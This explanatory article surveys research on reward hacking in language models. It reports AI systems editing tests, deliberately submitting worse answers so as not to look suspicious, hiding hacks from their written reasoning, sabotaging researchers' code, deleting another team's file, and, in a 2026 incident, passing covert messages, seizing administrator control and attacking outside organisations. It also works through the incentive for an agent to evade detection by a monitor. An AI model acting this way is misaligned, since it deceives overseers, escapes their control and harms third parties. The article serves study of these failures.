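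For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to produce hacking with reward training. The researchers suspect that their Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's open models did so much more easily in the group's imitation experiments. These results are consistent with the leap-year calculation, in which reward training makes cheating common only if the model tries it, cheating is rewarded, and honest solutions are comparatively rare.

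### Following the grader

A low hacking rate can also mislead, because a model may behave well only where good behavior earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so a copy could not imitate an AI in the documents.

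The table shows how often an early and a late version of o3, from a training run that included no safety training, broke a promise to a supervisor. Each version had to promise not to use an editing tool, then choose between breaking the promise and failing the task.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
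| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, whereas an imitator's would depend on what people do in the same situation. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. They also tested preferences about coding style, and when the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, later versions of the model increasingly sided with the grader. The model's choices changed much less in disagreements that didn't involve the grader, so later versions were not simply more obedient to whatever the documents said.

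This is the best evidence that reward training can gradually replace human habits with attention to the grader. But the released o3 also had safety training, which these versions lacked. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

Models that had learned to cheat responded even more strongly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded two models for passing coding tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the grader's supposed preference for one way of writing a list affected the two models' code. For gpt-oss-120b, the effect was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

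Højmark and colleagues summarize related evidence from system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. Early in training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, its internal activity suggested that it was aware of a grader even though neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 represented more hackable tasks differently from less hackable ones, and the difference grew during training. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

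### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Learning to cheat can change how a model behaves in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with rewards on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model cheated in fewer than 1 percent of attempts at first, but soon learned to cheat regularly.

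The model also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent, it tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study. Earlier experiments had produced a similar change by training GPT-4.1 to imitate examples of cheating. This model learned to cheat from rewards, which is how models usually learn it in practice.

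MacDiarmid and colleagues first tried to correct the model with human-feedback training on ordinary conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three other measures worked better: preventing the model from hacking, using more varied situations in safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during reward training that hacking is acceptable.

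The last measure sounds counterproductive, and Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why it works. The account of language models as authors playing characters offers one possible explanation. Suppose 1 percent of the characters a model could play are malicious. If the instructions forbid cheating, malicious characters cheat half the time and the others 1 percent of the time. Once the character has cheated, the probability that it is malicious is

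(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

If the instructions allow cheating and all characters cheat equally often, the probability of a malicious character stays at 1 percent. By this account, training a model to cheat with permission, called inoculation, does little to make it act like a malicious character. But one 2026 study found that inoculation can hide the misbehavior until something in the model's situation triggers it.

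The most serious known incident happened at OpenAI in mid-2026. According to Rogero, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to communicate. Soon afterward, they reached the internet and attacked several organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. They were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

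This incident resembles the Outcome Pump more closely than editing a failing test does. A person asked to do well on a cybersecurity test would almost never attack another company to get the answers. The incident is therefore strong evidence that neither training on human text nor modern reinforcement learning reliably prevents extreme solutions.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains the attack as a result of incentives. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 2 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. It completes 20 percent of tasks if it follows the rules and 90 percent if it breaks them. If the monitor catches violations with probability m, breaking the rules earns more reward on average whenever

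0.9 − 2m > 0.2

which is true when m is below 0.35. The agent can also earn more by learning to avoid detection, so further training may make it less safe. Baum argues that such an agent comes to treat safety rules as obstacles, when they should tell it something about what its designers want. Separate training on safety may not fix this if the agent can tell which kind of training it is in.

### Penalizing what a model writes

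Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for cheating. This works partly because the models learned from people to explain their plans in ordinary language. Thaman found that the written reasoning included an explicit rationale for 72 percent of reward hacks.

Penalizing such statements can make them a less reliable guide to what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a small model's written reasoning. Google did not use the model in any product. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

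The model was also cheating more. A passage from Google's safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled:

(1.26 × 36.4) / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

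### Other explanations

Models may also cheat because they have read human text, which describes many hacks. Two of the models in *Countdown-Code* cheated 3 to 4 percent of the time before the experiment began. Human text probably supplies many of the methods, but rewards make them common. Anthropic's model had read about hacks and still cheated in fewer than 1 percent of attempts until reward training began.

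Badly designed tests are also to blame. Some coding benchmarks ask models to fix bugs that programmers fixed long ago, so the answer may be on the internet or in the project's history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit in which Cursor, which makes coding software, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63 percent of the problems it solved on one benchmark. Scores fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the internet and the project's history.

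Better-designed tasks help a great deal. Simple changes, such as removing files that contained answers, reduced exploits in Thaman's tests by 87.7 percent without making models less successful. But a loophole alone can't explain why R1-Zero used it far more often than V3 did. Closing one can also lead an agent to look for another. According to Rogero, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands that its agents were using to find answers on GitHub, the agents tried other commands.

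Greater ability might explain the rise too, because a more capable model can find more ways to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a study of impossible coding tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. However, Rogero notes that OpenAI's models were an exception in Cursor's audit, as Claude models were in the study of impossible tasks, and that more capable models hacked less in *SpecBench*.

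Recent results also suggest that developers can reduce hacking without making models less capable. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published tests of leading models in 25 scenarios that allowed cheating. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, cheated in 0.8 percent of tests, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose earlier models had produced many of the best-known cases of hacking.

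Low rates like these may not hold on harder tasks. Thaman found that models which almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find.
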